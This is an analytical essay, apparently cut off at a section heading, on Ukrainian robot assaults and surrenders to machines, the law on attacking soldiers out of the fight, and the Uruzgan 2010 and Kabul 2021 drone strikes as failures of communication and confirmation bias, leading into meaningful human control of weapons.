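A remotely driven robot can attack without the attacker's infantry present, which keeps them out of danger but also removes the people who would normally take prisoners. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region with robots, and two of the men inside surrendered to the machines.

### Two failed assaults and a cardboard sign

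Infantry had stormed the position twice without success, and soldiers had died. The brigade then sent four ground robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, according to its statement in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*. A New York Times report, republished by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, compares the robots to garden wagons. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and the first robot drove to the dugout entrance and exploded.

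The blast didn't fully destroy the dugout. "We got the order to hit it again," one of the soldiers says in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. A second robot drove up and stopped at the entrance. The Russians then wrote "We want to surrender" on a piece of cardboard and held it up.

Naber (2025) interviewed the crew for *Why Ukraine Remains the World's Most Innovative War Machine*. A drone pilot with the call sign Major flew up to the two men and signalled for them to follow. They walked behind the drone across open ground to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers put them face down and took them into custody. The capture was unplanned. The crew's commander, Vladyka, said the main mission was "to destroy the shelter along with the enemy".

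The accounts differ on some details. In Naber's version, the crew was still loading the second robot when the sign appeared. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the attack, says in *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* that it began with two explosive robots and that infantry assault groups were 5 kilometres away. His account fits the brigade's statement if the other two robots held back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a capture by the same brigade, in the same region and at about the same time. In that report, a robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out. This may be another operation or a garbled report of the same one.

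The brigade announced its success on 9 July 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). It became widely known only in April 2026, when President Zelensky said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* points out that he didn't name the operation, and that an earlier assault by the Khartiia Brigade north of Kharkiv also fits his description. That assault, in December 2024, used several dozen machines.

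The 3rd Assault Brigade claims, more narrowly, that it was the first to take prisoners in a robotic assault without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko call this hard to corroborate in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. Russian soldiers had already surrendered to aerial drones, so the claim depends on what counts as an assault. The claim also leaves out the soldiers who took the two men into custody.

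### Who drives, who watches and who decides

At least two people shared the work at the dugout. A 21-year-old with the call sign LaCoste operated the ground robot, while Major watched from the air. A bank of earth can block a ground robot's low camera, so in many attacks the person who can detonate the explosives depends on the drone pilot to describe what is happening around the robot.

In February 2026, Khartiia's robots attacked a school in Kupiansk that Russian troops were using to store ammunition. The drivers and pilots worked from a distant city, and relays carried the video and commands.

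Zinkevych says a human must always make the final decision, because he doubts that software can reliably tell friend from foe. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* describes the Ukrainian goal as automating most of the work while an operator still decides when to move, fire or detonate. But the operator may be carrying out somebody else's decision. At the dugout, the crew already had an order to strike again when the sign went up. If the pilot sees a surrender first, he needs to be able to stop the driver without waiting for the commander to withdraw the order.

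A robot full of explosives also gives its driver fewer choices than a gun does. He can't fire a warning shot or aim at one person and spare another. Detonating the robot destroys its camera, so only the drone can show who survived.

### 31,000 missions a month

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January total of 7,511, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. The totals count only successful missions. Units log these in Delta and earn points that they can spend on equipment, which gives them a reason to report every success.

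The ministry's monthly totals don't separate attacks from other missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* says most missions are for supply and evacuation, and soldiers have carried out "dozens" of assaults using robots with gun turrets. The New York Times report described more than 9,000 missions in March as operations by robots with explosives, guns or rockets. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry counted 9,072 missions of every kind that month.

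NC13, the unit behind the 2025 capture, had carried out more than 100 robot attacks by mid-April 2026. A CNN report from May, translated by the Ukrainian site Glavnoe, gives the number as 164. Even if all 164 took place in the first four months of 2026, they would be less than half a percent of the army's 35,571 robot missions in that period. Other units also attack with robots, but supply missions are clearly more common.

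NC13 estimates that its 164 assaults would otherwise have taken 2,300 soldiers, or about 14 per assault, and that half of them would have been killed or wounded. This assumes commanders would have sent infantry against every target, which they probably couldn't have done. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

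The CNN reporters watched six robots attack three targets. One got stuck on debris but freed itself. Another received false satellite signals, so its operators steered it along a route they had roughly worked out in advance. Four exploded, one overturned in a trench, and the Russians intercepted the other. Ukrainska Pravda's *3rd Assault Brigade releases footage showing its ground robots in action* (2026) describes an attack in which two of three robots reached their target despite at least four FPV drones, seven aerial bombs and six artillery strikes. The brigade chose to publish that footage, so the attack is unlikely to be typical.

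### The attack by 28 robots

The largest reported robot assault failed. In early November 2026, Russian channels published video of drones attacking 28 Ukrainian ground robots. According to the Russian description cited in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), eighteen of the robots carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosive charges.

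Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, places the attack near the village of Druzheliubivka on or shortly before 30 October. The Russians apparently saw the robots from far away and destroyed them mainly with FPV drones. It isn't clear that any robot got close enough to attack. Axe calls this the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but Defence24 had found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command by 6 November. The figure of 28 robots comes from the Russians, who won.

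Axe argues that the defeat matters little because ground robots are cheap and Ukraine is building tens of thousands of them, so the next 28 might get through. But more robots need more people. If each robot had its own driver, the attack would have taken 28 drivers as well as drone pilots, all using radio links in the same area. Slow machines crossing open ground in daylight are also easy targets, however many there are.

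Robots have done better as part of larger operations. During Operation Vivaldi, which ended in October 2026, heavy drones carried ground robots over the front and set them down behind Russian positions. Kyiv says it took more than 250 prisoners in an operation that used such robots and armoured carriers packed with explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*).

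### Why soldiers still have to follow

Robots can drive defenders out of a trench more easily than they can hold it. Most last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. Soldiers then have to come forward, if only to change batteries. Robert Tollast of RUSI told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

The Ukrainian army says a robot with a heavy machine gun held off Russian advances at a crossroads for 45 days, with only light maintenance and a recharge every two days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) adds that a drone overhead constantly looked for enemy movement and passed what it found to the remote operator. A gun with a clear field of fire can block a crossroads this way, but it can't check whether someone is hiding in the cellar behind it.

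Soldiers have to search houses themselves. The reconnaissance troops who cleared villages during Operation Vivaldi told The Kyiv Independent that a house usually took about 20 minutes, because they searched under sofas and checked the floors with a torch. FPV drones struck first, but couldn't always reach men deep underground.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. It mainly moves them out of the most dangerous places, which is still a large benefit.

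### Whom an operator may not attack

Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That covers a person who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who can't defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. The protection applies only if he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The protocol binds both Ukraine and Russia.

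The rule applies to people the attacker recognises as out of the fight and to those he should recognise as such "in the circumstances". An operator may have a defence if he misses a white cloth because the picture is too coarse, but not if he could have seen it and didn't bother to look.

A wound alone doesn't protect a soldier from attack, since a wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. This makes wounds especially hard to judge from a screen. When the school in Kupiansk collapsed, at least nine Russian soldiers were inside. The Ukrainian commander said that one crawled out and that an aerial drone then killed him. The attack was probably lawful if he was trying to escape and could still fight, but not if his wounds had left him helpless. A man may crawl because he is badly hurt or to stay out of sight, and a drone's video may not show which.

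### Surrendering to a machine

DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, notes that the law does not fully specify how soldiers should signal surrender. On land, they usually raise their hands and drop their weapons. Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) describes a procedure for surrendering to drones, which Ukraine added through its "I Want to Live" programme. A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline, raises both hands when a drone arrives and keeps looking at it. The pilot moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then leads him to Ukrainian soldiers.

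In an assault, the two sides have not arranged a surrender beforehand. The men in the dugout had time to write a sign because the first explosion left them alive and the second robot stopped. Russian prisoners told NC13 that they can hear its robots only from about 10 metres away. A robot at walking pace covers that distance in about seven seconds, which is hardly enough time to write a sign. The law does not require attackers to offer enemy soldiers a chance to surrender before attacking, so they did not have to hold back the first robot.

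The operator also has to be able to see the signal. If a drone hovers 20 metres up with a 60-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.2 centimetres. Letters 10 centimetres tall are about 8 pixels high, which may just be readable. From 500 metres, even with the narrow 10-degree view, the same letters are about 2 pixels high. On a thermal camera, a cardboard sign will usually look blank, because the ink and the card are at the same temperature. Raised hands are hard to see from directly overhead, because the arms point at the camera.

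Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that autonomous weapons would have trouble recognising surrender for two reasons. They would have to detect what a person is doing, such as leaving cover and dropping a weapon, in addition to identifying him as a soldier. They would also have to infer his intention from signals whose meaning depends on the situation. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so the first problem is now smaller. A remote operator is better placed to judge intention, because he knows what raised hands or a white shirt on a stick usually mean, but he still relies on the robot's sensors.

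*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (December 2025) answers the objection that machines would miss subtle signs of surrender or injury by arguing that critics misread the law. This reply is strongest for surrender, since Article 41 requires the surrendering soldier to express that intent clearly. It is weaker for the wounded, who may be unconscious and unable to signal.

Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can surrender to an aircraft. On the strict view, such a surrender has no effect because the crew can't take anyone into custody. American helicopter pilots in Iraq followed legal advice of this kind when they killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Articles of War supports the more common view that the answer depends on the circumstances. If a drone pilot can see a person's raised hands, acknowledge them and lead the person to a collection point, the pilot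 has much the same control as a single soldier sent to meet them, even if the drone is unarmed.

This view makes more sense for robot assaults, because on the strict view an army could weaken its duty to accept surrenders by replacing its infantry with machines. But the argument in Articles of War assumes that Ukrainian soldiers are waiting nearby, so it is harder to apply if the nearest ones are several kilometres away and can't move because of enemy drones.

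### Prisoners with no guards

In January 2026, the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid published a video of three Russians near Pokrovsk surrendering to a robot armed with a machine gun. The men, one of them bleeding, came out with their hands up, took off their equipment and lay down. Nobody could independently verify the video, and what happened to the men afterwards was unknown (Kohlmaier 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*). DevDroid's head of research says in Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre* that soldiers were probably nearby.

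The robot could make the men take off their equipment, but it couldn't search their clothes for a grenade. If they had run in three directions despite the threat of its gun, the operator would have had to choose between letting them go and shooting. The Third Geneva Convention treats shooting at escaping prisoners as an extreme measure and requires a warning first, which an operator would struggle to give without a loudspeaker.

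The bleeding man needed someone to treat him. A wound to a large artery can kill within minutes, well before a medic could walk several kilometres to him. A drone might drop a bandage, and the other two men might help him. A robot that normally carries casualties could also take him away, and Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* reports that one robot has already evacuated a prisoner. These measures don't fully replace a medic, but they are much better than leaving him there.

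Walking to captivity is dangerous too. The prisoners have to cross ground that both armies' drones are watching, and another Ukrainian crew may see only Russian uniforms moving towards its lines. Articles of War asks how the first crew would tell others that these men have surrendered. The crew could mark them in Delta, but that would protect them only if the other crew checked Delta before attacking.

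Under American military guidance, an army may not refuse a surrender because guarding or caring for prisoners would be inconvenient. If fighting makes it impossible to evacuate prisoners, Article 41 requires the army to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The operator may therefore have to let enemy soldiers go, even though they may fight again. That military disadvantage doesn't permit him to detonate the robot beside them.

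### Does a safe operator show more restraint?

Soldiers have reason to distrust raised hands. A Russian soldier pretended to surrender and then pulled out a grenade, and a member of the Ukrainian team that shot him called such encounters "a very big risk". The Russian lost his protection when he pulled out the grenade. Others who raise their hands are still protected, but soldiers who have seen one false surrender are likely to be quicker to shoot the next man who tries to surrender.

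Against a robot, the same Russian could have destroyed only a machine. DevDroid's larger armed robot costs about 25,000 euros. As an invented example, suppose one surrender in 20 is false. If robot operators wait every time instead of shooting, they lose one robot and take 19 prisoners. Soldiers who did the same might lose one or two of their own, and soldiers who shot everyone to avoid that risk would kill 19 people who were giving up. Waiting therefore risks much less when a robot stands in front of the dugout instead of soldiers.

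*Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* argues that killing enemy soldiers becomes harder to justify once a robot can capture them without putting a soldier at risk. Many lawyers would object that enemy soldiers who have not surrendered remain lawful targets, even if they could be captured. The argument is more convincing as a standard for armies to adopt than as a description of the law.

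Being safe gives the operator extra time, but this helps only if he uses it and can learn something from it. He may learn nothing new by watching a blurred thermal picture for another minute. He may also be under pressure to act because the robot's battery is running down, Russian drones are approaching, or his own infantry need the position destroyed. An explosive robot that waits may never get another chance to attack. A soldier at the entrance would be in much more danger, but he could hear someone inside shout that they were coming out.

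Distance may also make killing easier. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a reporter who spent time with drone units writes that the technological arms race has "sparked a moral descent". That is one observer's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of years of brutal war. In a modest counterexample, the 2025 crew set out to kill the men in the dugout and had an order to strike again, but stopped when it saw the sign. Crews have much more reason to publish videos of surrenders they accepted than of ones they missed, though, so such videos can't show how often operators hold back.

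In the doorway example, the robot should therefore go first and stop a few metres from the figure while the two soldiers wait behind a wall. Its camera is then close enough to show the person's hands, and the operator can use a loudspeaker to ask the person to raise them, turn around and step away from the house. If the person has a grenade, the blast hits the robot instead of the soldiers. If not, one soldier can come forward to search the person while the other covers the door. Without the soldiers, the operator could still wait but would have nobody to send to do the search.

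## Two strikes that followed hours of watching

Operators who are in no danger can take longer to study a target, but this can also make them more confident in a mistake. American crews and analysts watched three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for almost four hours in 2010, and one car in Kabul for eight hours in 2021. Both times they mistook civilians for attackers. People rather than software interpreted the video, and official investigators later questioned many of them about what they had seen and whom they had told.

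### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about three in the morning, helicopters landed a twelve-member American special forces team and some 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. The Taliban knew they were coming, and the team intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather. A few kilometres to the north, the crew of an American gunship noticed vehicles driving towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator drone took over the watch. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) explains that the people in the vehicles were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban have persecuted, who were travelling to Kandahar together at night because they thought it safer.

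The drone's pilot, its camera operator and a mission coordinator sat at an air base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed messages to the coordinator. The pilot spoke by radio to the team's air controller, who was with the ground commander, an army captain. The captain could order a strike, but he was seven miles (11 kilometres) from the vehicles and couldn't see them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

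The analysts in Florida had no direct line to the captain, so their warnings had to pass through the coordinator, the pilot and the controller. If each of the three passed on a warning correctly nine times out of ten, the captain would still miss more than a quarter of the warnings.

Two records make it possible to follow the messages. Major General Timothy McHale led the US Army investigation, whose report and appendices run to about 2,000 pages. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the crew's radio calls and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that compares the two almost minute by minute, shows how reports changed on the way:

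| Time | What people saw or concluded | What they told others |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | Analysts: a man with a possible weapon | Pilot to controller: a possible rifle |
| 05:36–05:38 | Analysts: one child, then two | Pilot to controller: "two possible children" |
| 05:41 | Drone crew: a scuffle in the back of a truck | Pilot to controller: possible human shields |
| After 06:30 | Drone crew: no heavy weapons | Helicopter officer, on the radio: trucks with heavy weapons |
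| 07:10 | Analysts: vehicles too far from the troops to be outflanking them | Pilot to controller: nothing about this |
| 07:38 | Analysts: 21 men, no women, two possible children | Pilot to controller: the same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The request for helicopters also changed. The captain had asked for them as a precaution, but the crews understood that American troops were already under fire.

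### How two children became one adolescent

The first report of a child annoyed the drone crew. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot passed the report on but added the word "possible". He later told McHale that the crew used that word when they weren't sure of something an analyst had reported.

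That is a reasonable habit, but the controller could not tell who was unsure. If he had been told "The analysts report two children, but we can't see them", he would have known that two groups of observers disagreed. He could only conclude from "two possible children" that nobody was certain.

The original messages may have been less definite than they now look. An intelligence sergeant who read them into the record for McHale's team said later that all the sightings had been "possible" before the attack, although none of the messages he read out contained the word.

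Two hours later, the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, in an exchange that Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) reprints. Without asking the analysts, the camera operator suggested an age of about 12, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The analysts then agreed and reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. He and the captain worked with Afghan fighters not much older than that, so the new wording removed much of the reason for caution.

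The analysts also made serious mistakes. They reported no women, although the vehicles carried women, and they supported the crew's sightings of three rifles, although nobody found a weapon in the wreckage. If the pilot had repeated every message word for word, the captain would still have had a partly false picture, but it would have included two children and a reason to think the vehicles were leaving.

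### The warning that the captain never received

Shortly before seven, two American fighter jets flew over by mistake, and the vehicles turned west. The controller thought they were either trying to outflank the team or avoiding contact. The analysts, following the route on a digital map, judged that the vehicles had passed every road they could have taken back to attack. They typed this to the coordinator, who replied that it was too soon to tell.

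The pilot never relayed the analysts' assessment. He told McHale's team that treating a flanking move as possible was "the most conservative call", because it protected the soldiers on the ground. His argument has some merit, since someone who wrongly reports that a threat has gone can get his own side killed, but it supports telling the captain about both possibilities. The lead analyst didn't know that the pilot hadn't passed on her message, and her team was astonished when the first vehicle blew up.

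The captain had other grounds for his belief. His Afghan partners said nobody drove down from there at night with lights on. Women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack, and he could hear shooting farther south. His controller had also received an intelligence report that the group in the north was trying to join fighters from another village. Better reporting from Nevada might not have changed his mind, but it would have given him contrary evidence to consider.

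### The last chance in Uruzgan

The special forces command post in Kandahar showed the drone's video on a large screen. During the night all three of its senior officers were asleep, and the junior officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks. The officer who relieved him at 07:35 fetched a military lawyer, who advised against an airstrike. The lawyer saw no hostile act or intention in the video, the vehicles were about 13 kilometres from the team and moving away, and the report of a child worried him. He was less consistent when questioned later, saying that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat all along.

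At 08:20, a colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, telephoned to press for a strike. He thought the vehicles were still driving towards Khod. When an investigator later pointed out that an icon in the corner of the video showed their direction, the colonel admitted that he had missed it. The Kandahar commander instead chose to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them, but nobody told the captain.

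Meanwhile, the captain cleared two smaller helicopters to attack at 08:43, and they fired at 08:46. He said he had reported his intention to Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30. The duty officer there said he would have stopped the attack if he had known. The copies of the captain's reports that McHale's team obtained ended before seven o'clock, so the team could not determine who was right.

The last good chance to prevent the strike therefore came in the minutes before 08:43, when the staff in Kandahar had a safer plan that had not reached the captain. He had probably switched off his satellite radio to save its batteries, but the staff could have typed a message to the drone crew for the pilot to read to the controller, as they had done at 06:58 to explain a radio fault. The controller could have called off the helicopters at any time before they fired, but he had no reason to.

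Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25 minutes. Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16.

### McHale's findings and the objections

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports McHale's conclusion that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were harmless. He also found that the command posts failed to give the captain the evidence and analysis that would have shown this, and that the captain didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement, but not with the intent of an order meant to reduce civilian deaths.

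The Air Force partly disagreed. Its investigator concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting positions and leaving the captain to decide what the movement meant. This division of labour would have been good if the captain had received all the relevant information, but he never received the analysts' assessment.

Holder also argues that the Americans searched the video for weapons, men of fighting age and a hostile manoeuvre because they needed to identify all three to justify an attack. According to Holder, they never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents, and McHale's team didn't treat this as a problem. Holder does not accuse the Americans of knowingly attacking civilians.

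The record supports much of this, though Holder overstates it in places. The coordinator did suggest that the vehicles might have given up and left, and the lawyer in Kandahar questioned the whole case for a strike. The crew's transcript also makes the people in Nevada look worse than everyone else, because it includes their private remarks but only what the others said over the radio.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

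During the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Over the following days, American forces received more than 60 reports of further threats. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. As many as six drones watched a compound that intelligence linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the team that directed the strike in Qatar.

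General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, gave the timeline in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published:

| Time | On the video | What the strike team made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound, and its occupants receive a bag | A car linked to the planned attack |
| 09:35 | Three men enter another compound | Nothing that ruled out an attack |
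| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | A possible match for a report that a cell leader was delivering supplies |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches | An accomplice, and an attack that could begin at any moment |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car | A larger second explosion, which seemed to confirm a bomb |

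The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation whose office was in the second compound. He had driven colleagues around and then gone home. The New York Times, which obtained footage from the office's security camera, reported that the containers he loaded held water for his family. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children. The children were aged 2 to 16, according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

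The strike team didn't know who the driver was, whose office he had visited, what the containers held or who was in the courtyard. Ahmadi's colleagues knew the first three, but nobody on the team knew to ask them. The video partly showed who was in the courtyard. Investigators found a child in footage recorded two minutes before the launch. Nobody noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News.

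Those two minutes were the last clear chance to stop the strike, because the crew could have held its fire if anyone had seen the child and spoken up. CNN later reported that the CIA did warn of civilians, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit. Analysts who share neither a room nor an open channel with the strike team need time to get a warning through. The team had attacked almost as soon as the car stopped, partly because hitting a parked car seemed less dangerous to bystanders.

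McKenzie said the strike had not been rushed, but also that his forces had been under extreme time pressure. Both can be true, because the team had eight hours to follow the car but only about two minutes to check the courtyard.

### Two inquiries into Kabul

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the main review. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The report remains classified, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes his conclusions on one page. He concluded that the people involved honestly believed they were stopping an attack. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he found no violation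 of the law of war and told reporters that the failure was "an aggregate process breakdown".

Central Command had already carried out its own investigation. It later released 66 partly redacted pages to The New York Times, which had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one of them after about 20 minutes. It also reports that within three hours, analysts believed three children were dead.

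On the day of the strike, however, a spokesman told the public that the second explosion indicated a large amount of explosives in the car. The most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike, but three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, still called the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times had identified Ahmadi.

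Hina Shamsi of the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Ahmadi's employer, said that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". Said's finding of confirmation bias supports her, but the two differ over what should follow. According to Baldor's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Said recommended no disciplinary action. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. Without the classified report, outsiders can't judge whether any individual was careless.

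Critics also reject Said's description of the strike as unique. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme, and The Intercept (2021) calls the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin". The time pressure in Kabul was unusual, but the crew in Uruzgan had made a similar mistake eleven years earlier, when there was no airport evacuation to protect.

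Ahmadi's first stop of the day is still in dispute. McKenzie maintained that the compound belonged to the Islamic State, and said that someone fired rockets from it the next day. The New York Times reported that Ahmadi had stopped at the home of his organisation's country director to collect a laptop. If the Times is right, the surveillance began with a mistake about the compound, and watching the car afterwards could not have corrected it.

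### Why more watching made them surer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. The effect can build up over hours. A careful observer would update his belief with each observation like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the person is an attacker ÷ chance of seeing it if he is not)

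Suppose a team first thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a driver is an attacker, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then sees eight things, such as a man handing over a bag, that are equally common among attackers and aid workers. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the team's estimate should stay at 5 percent. If the team instead treats each one as one and a half times as likely for an attacker as for an aid worker, the odds grow almost 26-fold and its estimate rises to 57 percent.

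In Uruzgan, almost anything the travellers did counted as evidence of guilt. When they stopped for the dawn prayer, the crew took it as something the Taliban do. When they got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left the weapons in the vehicles. When the vehicles turned away from the troops, this was seen as a flanking move. McHale's team asked the controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he said they could have driven north.

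A strike team can guard against this by deciding early what evidence would count against its theory. If the team in Qatar had agreed that a bomber would be unlikely to drive a loaded car into a courtyard where children lived, someone would have had a reason to look for children. Without such a test, another hour of video mostly gives the team more unclear events to misread. Misreading them is a failure of understanding, the second level of situation awareness, rather than of perception, the first.

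### Reforms and what became of them

After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He ordered training based on real cases, and standard terms for use under stress. The command that was supposed to revise the training closed in 2011. McChrystal also accepted McHale's recommendation to ban the phrase "military-aged male", because people who used it had come to presume hostility. The journalist Nick Turse found it still in use in 2013. An army handbook warned in 2012 that words like "flanking" can also lead to unfounded assumptions about intent.

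McChrystal had issued his order on reducing civilian deaths eight months before the helicopters fired. Type Investigations (2013) reports that a 2011 study by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis for the US military found such orders less effective than they should have been. Uruzgan suggests one reason, since the lawyer in Kandahar knew the order and applied it cautiously but wasn't advising the man who made the decision.

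After the Kabul strike, Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One proposal was a "red team", a person or group inside the strike team assigned to argue that the target is harmless. In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan that included such measures, a new centre for protecting civilians, and specialists in the commands that carry out strikes. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, and a year later the Pentagon turned much of the plan into standing policy.

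A dissenting reviewer would have helped in Kabul, where nobody seems to have been assigned to defend the innocent explanation. One would have helped less in Uruzgan, where dissenters in Florida and Kandahar already existed but needed a way to reach the captain and confirm that he had heard them. A reviewer also needs time. He would have had most of a day to question whether the white Corolla was a threat, but he could do little for the figure in the doorway, because the two soldiers reach that person in half a minute.

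By 2026, little of the American programme remained, because Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, had deeply cut its staff before the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures on how often dissenting reviewers changed or stopped a strike, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the cuts removed.

### The strikes that nobody investigated

Both cases are known in detail because they ended in disaster. A general would not collect 2,000 pages of evidence about a mission in which an analyst reported a child, the pilot repeated the report accurately and the commander held fire. Holder calls the Uruzgan documents the only public record of a drone crew's activities during a live operation, so there is no similar record of an ordinary mission to compare with these cases.

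This makes it hard to say which faults caused the deaths. Crews may soften analysts' reports in many missions that harm no civilians. If they do so in half of all missions, finding it in one disaster is little evidence of how dangerous it is. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that was one typed line among many that morning stands out to them. But Holder notes that McHale's team treated much of the crew's conduct as normal practice, which suggests that it wasn't limited to that night.

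Some research has addressed the imbalance by covering successes in preventing harm as well as failures. For example, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, by Sewall and Lewis, drew on interviews in Afghanistan and Qatar in 2010. A stronger test would take a random sample of missions, including those in which the crew never fired, and have reviewers who don't know the outcome compare what the analysts typed with what the commander heard.

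## What meaningful human control requires of a remote operator

People made every decision in the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, so both had a human in the loop in the usual sense. The term "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name what a human in the loop can still lack.

### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

Richard Moyes introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for Article 36, a British campaign group. He wanted the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and argued that efforts to prohibit fully autonomous ones should centre on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group said little about what the definition should contain. Wood (2026), who traces this history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, notes that both opponents and defenders of autonomous weapons adopted the phrase anyway. Governments at the UN weapons talks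 now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some of them found the older phrase too political, but the underlying idea has hardly changed.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a definite content. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions, which Wood quotes:

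- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- Tracing: at least one of the people involved must have "a proper moral understanding" to which the system's actions can be traced back.

The relevant reasons include facts, such as that an object is a tank. One way to check for tracking is to ask whether the behaviour would change if one of these facts changed. If a person in a doorway raises both hands, an arrangement that tracks reasons holds its fire, whether a soldier, an operator or a program notices the hands. Tracing requires that somebody understood what the system could do and why it was right to use it there, which a signature on a form doesn't show.

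The Uruzgan strike met neither condition, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. The children in the vehicles were a strong reason not to attack, but their presence did not affect the decision, and the captain who approved the strike did not understand who was there.

### Four tests for an operator

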